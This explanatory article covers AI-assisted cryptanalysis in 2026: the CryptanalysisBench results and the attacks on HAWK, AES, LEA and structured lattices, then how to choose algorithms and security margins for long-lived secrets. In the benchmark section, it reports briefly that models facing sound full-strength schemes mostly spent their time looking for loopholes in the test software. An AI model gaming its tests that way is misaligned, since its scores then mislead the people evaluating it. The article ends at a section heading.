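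If each of the 155 signs stands for one of 26 letters, the key has 155 × 4.7 ≈ 729 bits. Assuming French is about as redundant as English, the unicity distance is roughly 230 signs. The letter has more than five times that many, so a reading that makes sense throughout is very unlikely to be an accident. Five signs are still ambiguous because they appear only once. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains a list of unsolved historical ciphers, has marked the letter as solved.

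Specialized software could already solve ciphers of this type, but someone had to transcribe the signs and care enough to try. Church told AFP, in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". Tomokiyo says in the same report that AI has solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September 2026, and that some of the rest may remain unsolved for years because there is less data to help solve them. A secret is therefore no longer safe just because nobody would bother to crack it. The method doesn't work on modern ciphers, because the solver can't tell whether it is getting closer. A half-right key to an old cipher gives half-readable text, but an AES key with even one wrong bit gives text that looks as random as the text from any other wrong key.

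The unicity distance also helps in judging claimed solutions. According to Cryptiana (2026), Tomokiyo's blog, the sculptor Jim Sanborn received tens of thousands of claimed solutions to K4, a 97-character passage on his sculpture at CIA headquarters, once people began sending in meaningless AI-generated decryptions. Every free choice in a method counts as part of the key, so a solver who may invent any method can get almost any text out of 97 characters.

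*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) presents a stronger case. The puzzle consists of 64 numbers at the end of a 1653 book by Sir Thomas Urquhart. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, treated each number as the position of a word in one of the book's 32 petitions, and the first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II. Sixty-four letters contain about 205 bits of redundancy, and such a simple rule uses up few of them. The solution is still disputed. One reader comment under Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) links to a claimed refutation, and another quotes an unsourced statement that the numbers don't appear at that place in the original printing.

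### Decoys for wrong keys

Cryptiana also describes a design by the 16th-century cryptographer Blaise de Vigenère in which one ciphertext allows two readings. Honey encryption, which Ari Juels and Thomas Ristenpart introduced in 2014, extends this idea so that every wrong password produces a plausible false message. It is meant for messages protected only by a weak password.

*How Much Does GenoGuard Really "Guard"?* (2019) explains that the main component is a distribution-transforming encoder, which turns the message into a number called a seed. An ordinary cipher then encrypts the seed. Suppose a medical test comes back negative 70% of the time, unclear 25% and positive 5%. The encoder assigns seeds 0 to 69 to "negative", 70 to 94 to "unclear" and 95 to 99 to "positive". To encode a positive result, it picks one of the last five seeds at random. An attacker who tries 1,000 wrong passwords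 gets 1,000 random seeds, of which about 700 decode to "negative", 250 to "unclear" and 50 to "positive". The attacker could have looked up those proportions beforehand. The scheme has to omit the usual check for tampering, which would show which password is right, so an honest user who mistypes the password also gets a decoy without any warning.

The decoys hold up only if the encoder's probabilities match the adversary's. Let p(m) be the probability that the encoder assigns to a message m, and q(m) the probability that the adversary assigns to it, given everything it knows. By Bayes' rule, the adversary should weight a password that decrypts to m by

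(prior probability of the password) × q(m) / p(m)

If p and q agree on every message, the ratio is always 1, and the adversary learns nothing from the ciphertext about which password is right. If the adversary has the better model, the real message tends to get a high ratio and the decoys low ones.

If a message has 100 letters, the encoder needs 2 bits per letter for this kind of text, and the adversary's model needs only 1.5, the ratio for the real message is about 2^50. The decoys come from the encoder's distribution, so their average ratio is at most 1, and no more than about one in 2^50 can reach the same value. With 2^34 candidate passwords, the real message will almost certainly have the highest ratio. The protection ends at a message length of about 34 / 0.5 = 68 letters, which is the password's 34 bits divided by the difference in bits per letter between the two models. This is the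 unicity distance again, with the encoder's extra 0.5 bits per letter in place of the redundancy of English.

In 2020 encoders for language were poor. Panchal (2020), in *Differential Privacy and Natural Language Processing to Generate Contextually Similar Decoy Messages*, wrote that existing decoys did not fully model human language and that gibberish would not fool an attacker. *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020), a survey, called building an efficient and precise encoder the main challenge in extending the method to new applications. An owner using a language model as the encoder could now produce fluent decoys. But an adversary also uses context to judge which messages are likely. With a search engine, they can discard a decoy that places the sender in a city they had already left, or that mentions the wrong colleague. The encoder is also fixed at encryption, while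 an adversary can save the ciphertext and return to it years later with a better model and more records.

Honey encryption suits secrets with a simple, known distribution, such as randomly assigned PINs, because no model can predict them better than the encoder does. For a letter or a medical history, using a random key is much safer than relying on a weak password and decoys.

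## Judging ciphers by what AI systems have broken so far

Nobody can prove that trying every key is the fastest way to break a practical cipher, so people judge ciphers by how well they have resisted attacks. Since 2026, those have included attacks by AI models. The largest collection of these is CryptanalysisBench, which Fluri and colleagues published in July 2026.

The benchmark consists of 191 tasks, each about one scheme. Almost all the schemes come from four competitions that NIST ran to choose a block cipher (won by AES), a hash function, lightweight ciphers for small devices, and quantum-resistant public-key schemes. The designers meant the schemes for real use, so their weaknesses are accidental. AES is the only competition winner included. The results therefore show how AI models do against serious designs that mostly lost, and only indirectly how the models would do against a standard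 such as ML-KEM.

People had already found practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. The researchers found no published practical attack on 138 of the other 142. Each of the 142 appears at full strength and in three weakened versions, with shorter keys, for example, or fewer rounds. A round is one pass through the scrambling step that a cipher repeats, and each extra round makes the result harder to unscramble.

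An agent has two hours to write an attack script, which the researchers then run against fresh secrets. Depending on the task, the script has to recover a key, forge a message, find two inputs with the same digest or win an indistinguishability game. Recovering one key is sufficient proof because guessing it by luck is practically impossible. But a script can easily win one indistinguishability game by luck, so it has to win at least 17 out of 20, which blind guessing would achieve about once in 800 tries.

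| Model | Schemes with known practical attacks, solved out of 49 | Other schemes broken in at least one version, out of 142 | Share of the other schemes broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |

The models solved 65% to 86% of the schemes with known attacks, and each broke between 6 and 12 of the others at full strength. GLM-5.2 is the weakest of the five, but anyone can download and run it without a company's safeguards. The researchers couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

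These scores will probably be out of date soon. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 solved 9 of the 49 schemes, while Sonnet 4.6 solved 34. Scores also rise when models have more time. Mythos 5 solved 42 schemes with two hours per task and 47 with sixteen.

### What the full-strength breaks were

Together, the five models broke 14 different schemes at full strength in the two-hour runs. In ten cases they exploited a bug in the code that the designers had submitted. A faulty routine in EMBLEM's code, for instance, filled part of the public key with zeros. Such a bug endangers anyone who runs that code, but it can be fixed without changing the cipher.

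Two more schemes, LIMA and DAGS, had gaps in their specifications. LIMA's specification doesn't require the recipient to reject a second way of writing the same number, so an attacker can change a ciphertext's bytes without changing its meaning, then ask for the altered copy to be decrypted. The chosen-ciphertext game allows this because the attacker may request decryption of anything except the exact ciphertext under attack. All five models found the gap in LIMA.

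Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself. SpoC loads the key into an internal state and scrambles it with a public, reversible procedure. If the message and its accompanying data are both empty, the 128-bit version skips the first scrambling. The attacker requests encryptions of an empty message and a single block, and the two replies together reveal the whole state after one scrambling. The attacker then runs the procedure backwards to get the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, with the same two queries.

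KINDI is a scheme for delivering keys. Most such schemes check an incoming ciphertext by encrypting the recovered message again and comparing the result with the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers left this step out to save time, relying on a proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. The proof is wrong, because small changes to a ciphertext can leave the delivered key the same. Mythos 5 sent altered ciphertexts, recorded which changes affected the delivered key, and worked out the private key from the pattern.

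NIST standardized neither scheme. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier publication of either flaw, and both attacks run in practice. They are therefore the benchmark's strongest evidence that models can find flaws expert reviewers missed. But two flawed designs are a much smaller result than readers might expect from the headline figure of 6 to 12 breaks per model.

The results on weakened versions need a similar correction. Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes by real cryptanalysis in the easiest versions and roughly eight in the hardest. Some of the other wins relied on faults that the original schemes don't have. The reduced settings, which the researchers chose with help from Claude Opus 4.8, had introduced those faults. When the models were given a full-strength scheme with no visible flaw, most spent the remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software.

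### Recall or rediscovery

A model may break an old scheme because its training data included the paper that broke the scheme. This would still help an attacker open old files, but it would be weak evidence about new ciphers. Fluri and colleagues read the models' working for all the solved schemes with known attacks. About 78% of each model's solutions exploited the design rather than a bug, but the working can't always show whether the model derived the attack or remembered it. On one scheme, TRIAD, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed but that it had to work from first principles anyway.

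As a check, the researchers included AIMer, a signature scheme that won a Korean competition. Cryptanalysts published an efficient attack on its core in May 2026, and the models' stated training cutoffs are all January 2026 or earlier. The attack applies when someone uses the same secret with many different public starting values. Each starting value gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so having fewer makes the task harder. The published method needs at least 11 starting values and takes about 33 hours with 11 or about an hour with 15.

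Six models tried the task. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 succeeded with an unlimited supply of starting values. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 succeeded with 150 and again with 25, by combining pairs of equations so that the secret cancelled out. This attack isn't in the paper and needs about 24 starting values. No model succeeded with 15 or 11, and none found the paper's main method. So the models could devise a working attack that they had not read, but in this one case they fell well short of the best human result.

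Most failures elsewhere came from running out of time, not from missing the weakness. Mythos 5 solved 57 tasks only in the sixteen-hour run, but it had already found the weakness in about 49 of them during the two-hour run. It needed the extra hours to write the solver or let it finish. The nine additional full-strength breaks again mostly exploited bugs in code. More time therefore turned known ideas into working attacks but produced few new ones against sound designs.

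### From trained networks to research agents

Researchers had tried machine learning on ciphers long before language models could write attack scripts. In 2019, Aron Gohr trained a neural network to recognize patterns in ciphertexts from a weakened version of Speck, a small block cipher. In 2022, Emily Wenger and colleagues trained networks to attack learning with errors. Later attacks of this kind recovered secrets at realistic sizes only when most of the secret's numbers were zero.

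In this approach, the network has to learn the cipher's hidden pattern from examples, but a good cipher's examples contain nothing it can learn. Training reduces the error through a series of small adjustments, and *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that every wrong key produces the same error, so there is no direction in which to adjust. The same obstacle stops a historical-cipher solver from working on AES.

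A language model used as a research agent reads published attacks, derives new ones mathematically and tests them on a computer, much as a human cryptanalyst does, so it doesn't need to learn the pattern from ciphertexts. The same article's author argued in 2025 that AI would attack software and people, "never the math". He withdrew that claim in July 2026, when Anthropic published two attacks on the mathematics of ciphers, found with its model Claude Mythos Preview.

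### How the attack on HAWK works

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, so it doesn't encrypt data. It was a candidate in NIST's search for additional quantum-resistant signatures and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its security depends on a lattice problem, so the attack is relevant to how secure the mathematics behind public-key cryptography is.

The lattice in HAWK is an ordinary square grid in 2n dimensions, where n is 512 for HAWK-512. The private key is a set of short vectors that describes the grid. The public key lists the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions. Anyone with this list has a rotated copy of the grid and can check signatures. To forge signatures, an attacker has to work out how to rotate the grid back.

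1. A square grid has many symmetries, such as swapping two axes. The rotation hides them. In 2025 van Gent and Pulles, in *HAWK*, proved that an attacker who knew one suitable symmetry could reduce the problem to at most half the dimensions, which would halve the number of security bits. Nobody had found a way to get one.
2. For speed, HAWK's designers built the grid from polynomials in a number ζ (zeta), one of the complex roots of 1. Replacing ζ with −ζ reverses the sign of every odd power. Mythos Preview discovered that this sign change leads to a symmetry of the required kind.
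3. The symmetry depends on the private key, so the attacker can't write it down directly. But Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, show how to compute a second lattice, with n dimensions, from the public key alone. The symmetry is one of the shortest vectors in it.
4. The second lattice is also nearly a square grid. In n/2 + 1 directions its points are one unit apart, and in the other n/2 − 1 they are √2 units apart. An existing method by Léo Ducas finds a shortest vector in such a lattice by solving many smaller problems, each with no more than n/2 + 1 dimensions.
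5. Once the attacker has the symmetry, the method of van Gent and Pulles yields a key that can sign messages.

The hardest step in attacking HAWK-512 is now finding shortest vectors in 257 dimensions, whereas earlier attacks had to work on the full 1,024-dimensional lattice. This takes much less work, though the work still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK that the designers had published as a challenge, from 2^64 operations to 2^38. The 2^64 figure is doubtful because, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, the paper itself has 2^62 and 2^38 under one way of counting, and 2^74 and 2^52 under another. In every case, the attack reduces the work by a factor of 2^22 to 2^26, and in practice it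 recovered two HAWK-256 keys in a few hours on one server.

Nobody has run the attack on the versions of HAWK meant for use. *Beyond LWE* (2026) estimates that it reduces the work of breaking HAWK-512 from 2^150 to 2^108 operations, and HAWK-1024 from 2^288 to 2^182. Even 2^108 operations would be about 300,000 times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. These estimates are cautious. Under the less strict assumptions in HAWK's own specification, the attack would take about 2^81 and 2^147 operations, roughly the halving that van Gent and Pulles had predicted.

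The discovery took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use. Anthropic ran several copies of the model together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on organizing the work. One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

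A second team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different method, described in an anonymous preprint dated 17 July. This attack is weaker than Anthropic's because it needs shortest-vector searches in 3n/4 + 1 dimensions, but it shows that the ability to attack HAWK wasn't confined to one company's unreleased model.

Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's security, but its main attraction was efficiency. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) records that HAWK left the competition on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack. The attack relies on HAWK's particular symmetry and doesn't apply to ML-KEM or to the lattice signatures NIST has selected.

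### Seven rounds of AES and thirteen of LEA

In Anthropic's other July result, Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on seven-round AES-128. The full cipher has ten rounds, and cryptanalysts study shortened versions to measure its security margin.

The method is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker builds a huge table of fingerprints, which describe how data can look halfway through the cipher. They then guess some bytes of the key, use them to calculate from the outside towards the middle, and look up the result in the table. A match suggests the guess is right.

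The best earlier attack, from 2013, required guessing nine bytes of the key. Mythos found a fingerprint that doesn't depend on one of those bytes, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. The new fingerprint takes much longer to compute, so Mythos also had to find ways to speed up the computation. Overall, the running time falls from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, making the attack about 200 to 800 times faster.

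However, the attacker also needs the owner of the key to encrypt 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion blocks a second. Speeding up the calculation is of little use when collecting the data takes far longer. Anthropic's researchers also give a version that balances calculation time and data. Its complexity is 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 in 2013, an improvement of less than three bits.

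Progress on attacking seven rounds of AES does not carry over to the full ten. The best attacks need about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven, so each added round greatly increases the work. The best known attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key.

Anthropic's first attempts to attack AES produced nothing because Claude kept concluding that no improvement was possible. A researcher then sent a few short messages telling it to look for something new and worth publishing. Claude found the central idea three days after the last message.

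The result for LEA, a lightweight cipher in an international standard for small devices, is more striking, though less well known. LEA has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations, so it was only theoretical. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview recovered 13-round keys in under an hour on a desktop computer, using fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, or about 17 gigabytes of data. Some keys are harder to recover than others. As of July, the company had not published the details. This attack does not put the full cipher at risk, because the full cipher has 11 more rounds.

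Mythos also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another block cipher. It improved existing attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten.

### The lattice papers of 30 November 2026

HAWK's flaw was specific to one scheme. Four months later, Anthropic published a set of four papers with a result about the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and its counterpart for signatures, ML-DSA. Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, had seen drafts, and the group published an assessment the same day. Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says* dates the first private copies to 16 November, which left about two weeks for review.

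According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the main paper describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured versions of learning with errors. If the problems grow in a particular way, the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

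Such an algorithm can be much faster than other algorithms on enormous problems and much slower on problems of ordinary size. As an invented example, suppose existing attacks on a problem of size n need 2^(n/4) operations and a new one needs 2^((log₂ n)³).

| Problem size n | Existing attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2^128 | 2^729 |
| 4,096 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,728 |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,744 |
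| 65,536 | 2^16,384 | 2^4,096 |

In this example, the new attack is useless at size 512 and doesn't overtake the old one until n passes 8,192, where no computer could run either. Anthropic's algorithm is similarly impractical against the deployed standards. Root.cz reports CIRG's assessment that the algorithm would need more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The smallest ML-KEM is meant to be about as hard to break as AES-128, so the new method needs at least 2^800 times as much work as existing attacks, which nobody can carry out either.

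News reports disagree about what the figure 2^1000 counts. NPR says it counts quantum bits, citing reviewers who spoke anonymously before publication. But CIRG's figure counts operations. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) also reports the group as saying the attack needs at least a 302-digit number of operations, and 2^1000 has 302 digits. The two versions aren't equivalent, since a small quantum computer could in principle perform a huge number of operations if it ran for long enough. Either way, no machine could ever finish the attack in its present form.

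The result matters more for how security grows as keys get longer. The usual remedy for a scheme that turns out weaker than expected is to increase its size. In the invented example, going from 16,384 to 32,768 doubles the security bits against the existing attack, from 4,096 to 8,192, but adds only 23% against the new one. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports a similar conclusion from CIRG, that if the standards grew in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

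The result also weakens the Kyber designers' case for treating the structured problem behind ML-KEM like the unstructured one. At practical sizes, the best attacks still don't use the structure. In a statement quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic now calls the result "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future". Anthropic still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

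Anthropic says that the other three papers, by contrast, increased its confidence in plain lattices. CIRG also thinks plain lattices may be harder to attack, but schemes built on them are slower. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the four papers together as covering attacks by ordinary and quantum computers, how solving one lattice problem helps solve another, and better estimates of how well existing techniques work. According to Coin Insider, none of the four improves attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes.

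CIRG expects researchers to improve the quantum algorithm soon. No one knows whether any improvement could make it require fewer resources than existing attacks on the actual standards. In the meantime, the group recommends going ahead with the move to quantum-resistant encryption.

A related paper from the same month, *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), presents a method that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found in conversation with the paper's author. The method solves a problem related to learning with errors but does not break learning with errors itself. In the dihedral coset problem, the solver receives many quantum states, each of which combines a random value with the same value shifted by a secret amount, and has to find the shift. Cryptographers can convert learning with errors into similar states, but the conversion supplies only a polynomial number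 of clean states, and the algorithm uses more. To attack the plain version of learning with errors, someone would have to find a conversion that yields more states or an algorithm that uses fewer.

### How different ciphers have held up

Anthropic warned in July that many ciphers in use have received too little scrutiny and may contain serious flaws that language models will soon find. Its own results fit this warning. Its model gained less than three bits on seven rounds of AES, probably the most studied cipher in the world, but turned a theoretical attack on 13 rounds of LEA into one that runs on a desktop. SpoC had also drawn less attention than AES, and its flaw was simple once someone considered an empty message. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* argues that the danger is greatest for ciphers that companies have designed for their own industrial equipment, military products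 and small devices. A $100,000 search is cheap compared with hiring a team of specialists, so being too obscure to attract such a team no longer protects a cipher much.

On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, the Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green instead separates symmetric ciphers from public-key schemes, and expects the symmetric ciphers to hold up better. The designer of a symmetric cipher can combine many operations that are quick to apply and hard to untangle, and is free to add more. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, except for whoever holds the private key. People have found only a few such problems, and Green thinks too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain to be found.

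The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him. HAWK lost up to half its security bits, and the November papers lowered confidence in structured lattices, while AES was barely affected. Attacks on other public-key families improved too. In July Markku-Juhani Saarinen reported AI-assisted attacks that recovered challenge keys for McEliece, an encryption scheme that uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a paper of 23 November used AI-assisted optimization to make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient.

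SpoC is an exception, because it is symmetric and was completely broken. But Green's argument is about the scrambling procedure, and SpoC's was sound. The flaw was in the rules for using it. A symmetric scheme can still fail if its designers combine sound parts badly, and people have had less time to find such mistakes in a new design.

Green also argues that checking attacks has become harder than producing them. Mythos developed the AES attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct. Models also produce many results that look right but aren't. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Saarinen has proposed that every AI-assisted attack come with either a working demonstration on a smaller version of the scheme or a proof that a computer can check.

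Anthropic supported the main claims of its November lattice papers with proofs in Lean, a language in which software verifies each step. This partly answers an objection from Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits, who told the Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify because the quantum computers they target don't exist. A Lean proof can be checked without a quantum computer, but people still have to confirm that the statement it proves is the one that matters. They also have to estimate separately how much computation is needed at practical sizes, because a correct theorem about huge problems doesn't establish that.

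The November release mattered little for bank accounts or messages sent today, and some critics thought it deserved little attention. Mert Mumtaz, who runs the cryptocurrency infrastructure company Helius, called it a "complete NOTHINGBURGER" before the papers came out and repeated the verdict afterwards. But the result was mathematically significant. One of the reviewers told NPR that the attack came as a surprise "as a theoretical matter", and someone choosing a cipher for a secret that must last fifty years has reason to care about a change in long-term confidence.

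Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had an early copy of the research, considered it very significant but asked why Anthropic had let fear about deployed encryption spread for days. According to The Tech Portal, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written on the Friday before the papers' release that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming and that it would not endanger deployed systems. On Sunday an Anthropic engineer posted a link to CIRG's website without explanation. People outside the field could not tell what kind of break to expect until the papers appeared on Monday evening.

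Some attacks by human analysts have been far more damaging than anything AI systems have done so far. Of the 49 schemes in CryptanalysisBench with known practical attacks, 47 were NIST candidates. All but one of these left their competitions in the first or second round. The exception, a public-key scheme called SIKE, had reached the fourth round when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their attack used extra information that SIKE published in each public key, and it took about an hour on a laptop at a size intended for real use. No model in the benchmark reproduced the attack within two hours, and Mythos 5 needed almost nine hours to carry out the published version. SIKE had been open to public scrutiny for nearly five years before it was broken, so surviving that long is good evidence that a cipher is secure but doesn't guarantee it.

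## Choosing algorithms and margins for secrets that must last

If someone breaks a cipher in 2040, anyone who kept a ciphertext made with it in 2026 can read it. Security engineers call saving ciphertexts for this purpose "harvest now, decrypt later". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already doing this. Re-encrypting the original with a better cipher doesn't protect the copies an adversary already has. A long-lived secret therefore needs to be encrypted, from the first time it is sent, with an algorithm that will stay secure for as long as the secret must be kept.

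Few secrets have to last as long as the NSA's. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but that he doesn't much mind if someone can read his Amazon purchase history by then. Medical records need to stay secret for a length of time somewhere between the two.

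### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the timing problem as an inequality. A secret is safe if

secrecy lifetime + migration time < time until a break

Migration time is how long the owner needs to replace the old scheme everywhere. It is included because the owner keeps producing ciphertexts under the old scheme until the migration ends, and the last of them must also stay secret for the full lifetime. Preneel's lecture slides, *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (2026), rearrange the same sum to give the latest year to start migrating. With a break in 14 years, a four-year migration and secrets that must last ten years, that year is 2026 + 14 − 4 − 10 = 2026.

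Suppose a hospital sends records over connections that rely on elliptic curves, an older type of public-key cryptography. If the records must stay secret for 25 years and migration takes four years, the left side is 29 years.

| Guess for the break | Years away | Latest safe start | Exposure of a record sent in 2030, at the end of the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already within a rich state's reach | 0 | 1997 | All 25 years |
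| 2040 | 14 | 2011 | 15 years, from 2040 to 2055 |
| 2066 | 40 | 2037 | None |

The guess of 2040 is Preneel's. The guess of zero is more plausible than it looks. Mozilla's engineers assume in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key scheme.

Under the first two guesses, the hospital has already missed the date and can only limit the damage. Each month it cuts from the migration protects a month's worth of new records. Under the third guess, it has eleven years to spare if the migration takes four years. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* gives the UK government's timetable, which allows nine years for the whole transition, until 2035. If the hospital also needs nine years, it has to start by 2032 under the third guess.

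The break date in the inequality is the year the first adversary can carry out the attack, which may be long before anyone publishes it. Each scheme has its own break date. For example, a record that the hospital encrypts on its own disk, under a symmetric key it never transmits, doesn't depend on elliptic curves.

Digital signatures have a secrecy lifetime of zero because they hide nothing. An adversary that learns to forge them in 2040 can't go back and impersonate a server in 2026, so the usual advice is to replace key exchange first. US deadlines for the most important federal systems follow the same order, with key exchange due by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031.

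### What quantum computers do to each type of scheme

RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. Elliptic-curve schemes rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is finding how many times a known point on a curve was added to itself to reach another known point. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently.

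To factor a number N, the method picks a smaller number a and looks at the remainders of a, a², a³ and so on after division by N. These remainders repeat with some period r. For N = 15 and a = 7, they are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so r = 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, which gives the answer. (If r is odd or the factors turn out to be trivial, the method tries another a.)

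Finding the period r is the hard part, and no known method does it quickly on an ordinary computer when N has thousands of bits. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for a superposition of many exponents, then apply a Fourier transform that makes a measurement likely to reveal r. The work grows only polynomially with the length of N, so moderately longer keys don't help much.

Grover's algorithm, from 1996, speeds up any search, but only reduces the number of steps to about its square root. Finding a 128-bit key would take about 2^64 steps, which have to run one after another. Even a quantum computer that performed a million of them a second, a generous assumption, would need about 460,000 years. Sharing the search among a million such machines would still take 460 years. It would be only a thousand times faster because each machine gains less from a smaller search. A 256-bit key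 raises the number of steps to about 2^128, which removes any remaining concern.

Nobody has found a quantum attack on lattice problems that compares with Shor's algorithm. According to *Beyond LWE*, the best estimates for finding the shortest vector in d dimensions are about 2^(0.292d) operations on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.257d) on a quantum computer with a special kind of memory. The quantum computer therefore reduces the number of security bits by about 12%.

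### What each option assumes and what it costs

The table starts with the options that need the weakest assumptions. The sizes for the quantum-resistant public-key schemes are for versions meant to be about as hard to break as AES with a 192-bit key. Speeds are approximate and vary with the hardware.

| Option | What must be hard | Size in bytes | Speed | Quantum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-256, symmetric encryption | Untangling the cipher | 32 for the key, about 28 extra per message | Gigabytes a second | Grover |
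| SLH-DSA, hash-based signatures | Inverting a hash function | 48 for the public key, 16,224 to 35,664 per signature | Slow to sign, fast to check | Grover |
| FrodoKEM, plain lattices | Plain learning with errors | 15,632 for the public key, 15,744 for the ciphertext | About a millisecond | Small gain |
| HQC, error-correcting codes | Decoding a structured random code | About 4,500 and 9,000 | Under a millisecond | Small gain |
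| Classic McEliece, error-correcting codes | Decoding a disguised code | 524,160 and 156 | Slow to make keys, fast to use | Small gain |
| ML-KEM, structured lattices | Module learning with errors | 1,184 and 1,088 | Tens of microseconds | Small gain at deployed sizes |
| X25519, elliptic curves | Discrete logarithms | 32 and 32 | Tens of microseconds | Shor |
| RSA-3072 | Factoring | 384 and 384 | Milliseconds to decrypt | Shor |

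Symmetric encryption is the safest choice if the people who need the secret can share a key in advance. AES-256 uses 14 rounds instead of the 10 in AES-128, so it does about 40% more work, which few users notice. Its extra 128 key bits provide a margin against attacks that nobody has found yet. If an AI system found an attack that reduced security by 60 bits, AES-128 would become breakable in practice, while AES-256 would still have about 196 bits of security.

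Hash-based signatures need only a secure hash function. In the simplest version, the signer publishes the digests of two random numbers and later reveals the first number to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. A forger would have to find an input that hashes to the other digest. Each pair can sign only one bit, so SLH-DSA combines a huge number of such keys in a tree, which makes its signatures large. These signatures suit software updates and other things that people sign rarely.

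Code-based encryption used to be the conservative choice. Robert McEliece proposed his scheme in 1978, and attacks on it improved only modestly for decades. But *Beyond LWE* describes a series of attacks since 2024 on the codes it uses. The lowest 2026 estimates for the main step of the attack range from about 2^89 to 2^128 operations, though they rest on assumptions that researchers have tested only on small keys. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) now advises against new deployments of the scheme. HQC uses different codes, without the hidden structure that these attacks look for. NIST selected it in March 2025 as a second key-exchange standard in case lattice-based schemes fail.

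The November results raised confidence in plain lattices, but plain schemes have had problems too. In the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein describes an attack on an earlier version of FrodoKEM. If people sent 2^40 ciphertexts to one public key, a large but feasible computation could decrypt one of them. The designers have since revised the scheme. He also notes that a 2010 paper estimated about 150 bits of security for lattices of dimension 256, and that many small improvements in attacks have since brought the figure far lower. Two more papers claimed speedups in late 2025.

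These small, steady losses are the best argument for a large margin in any lattice scheme. ML-KEM comes in three sizes, and CIRG recommends the highest security level each application can support. The larger sizes should help even against the November attack, whose advantage appears as each structured block of numbers grows, because ML-KEM reaches higher levels by adding blocks of 256 numbers rather than enlarging them. Moving from the middle size to the largest, ML-KEM-1024, adds fewer than 900 bytes to each connection. The NSA already requires the largest size for national security systems, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

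### The warning about elliptic curves

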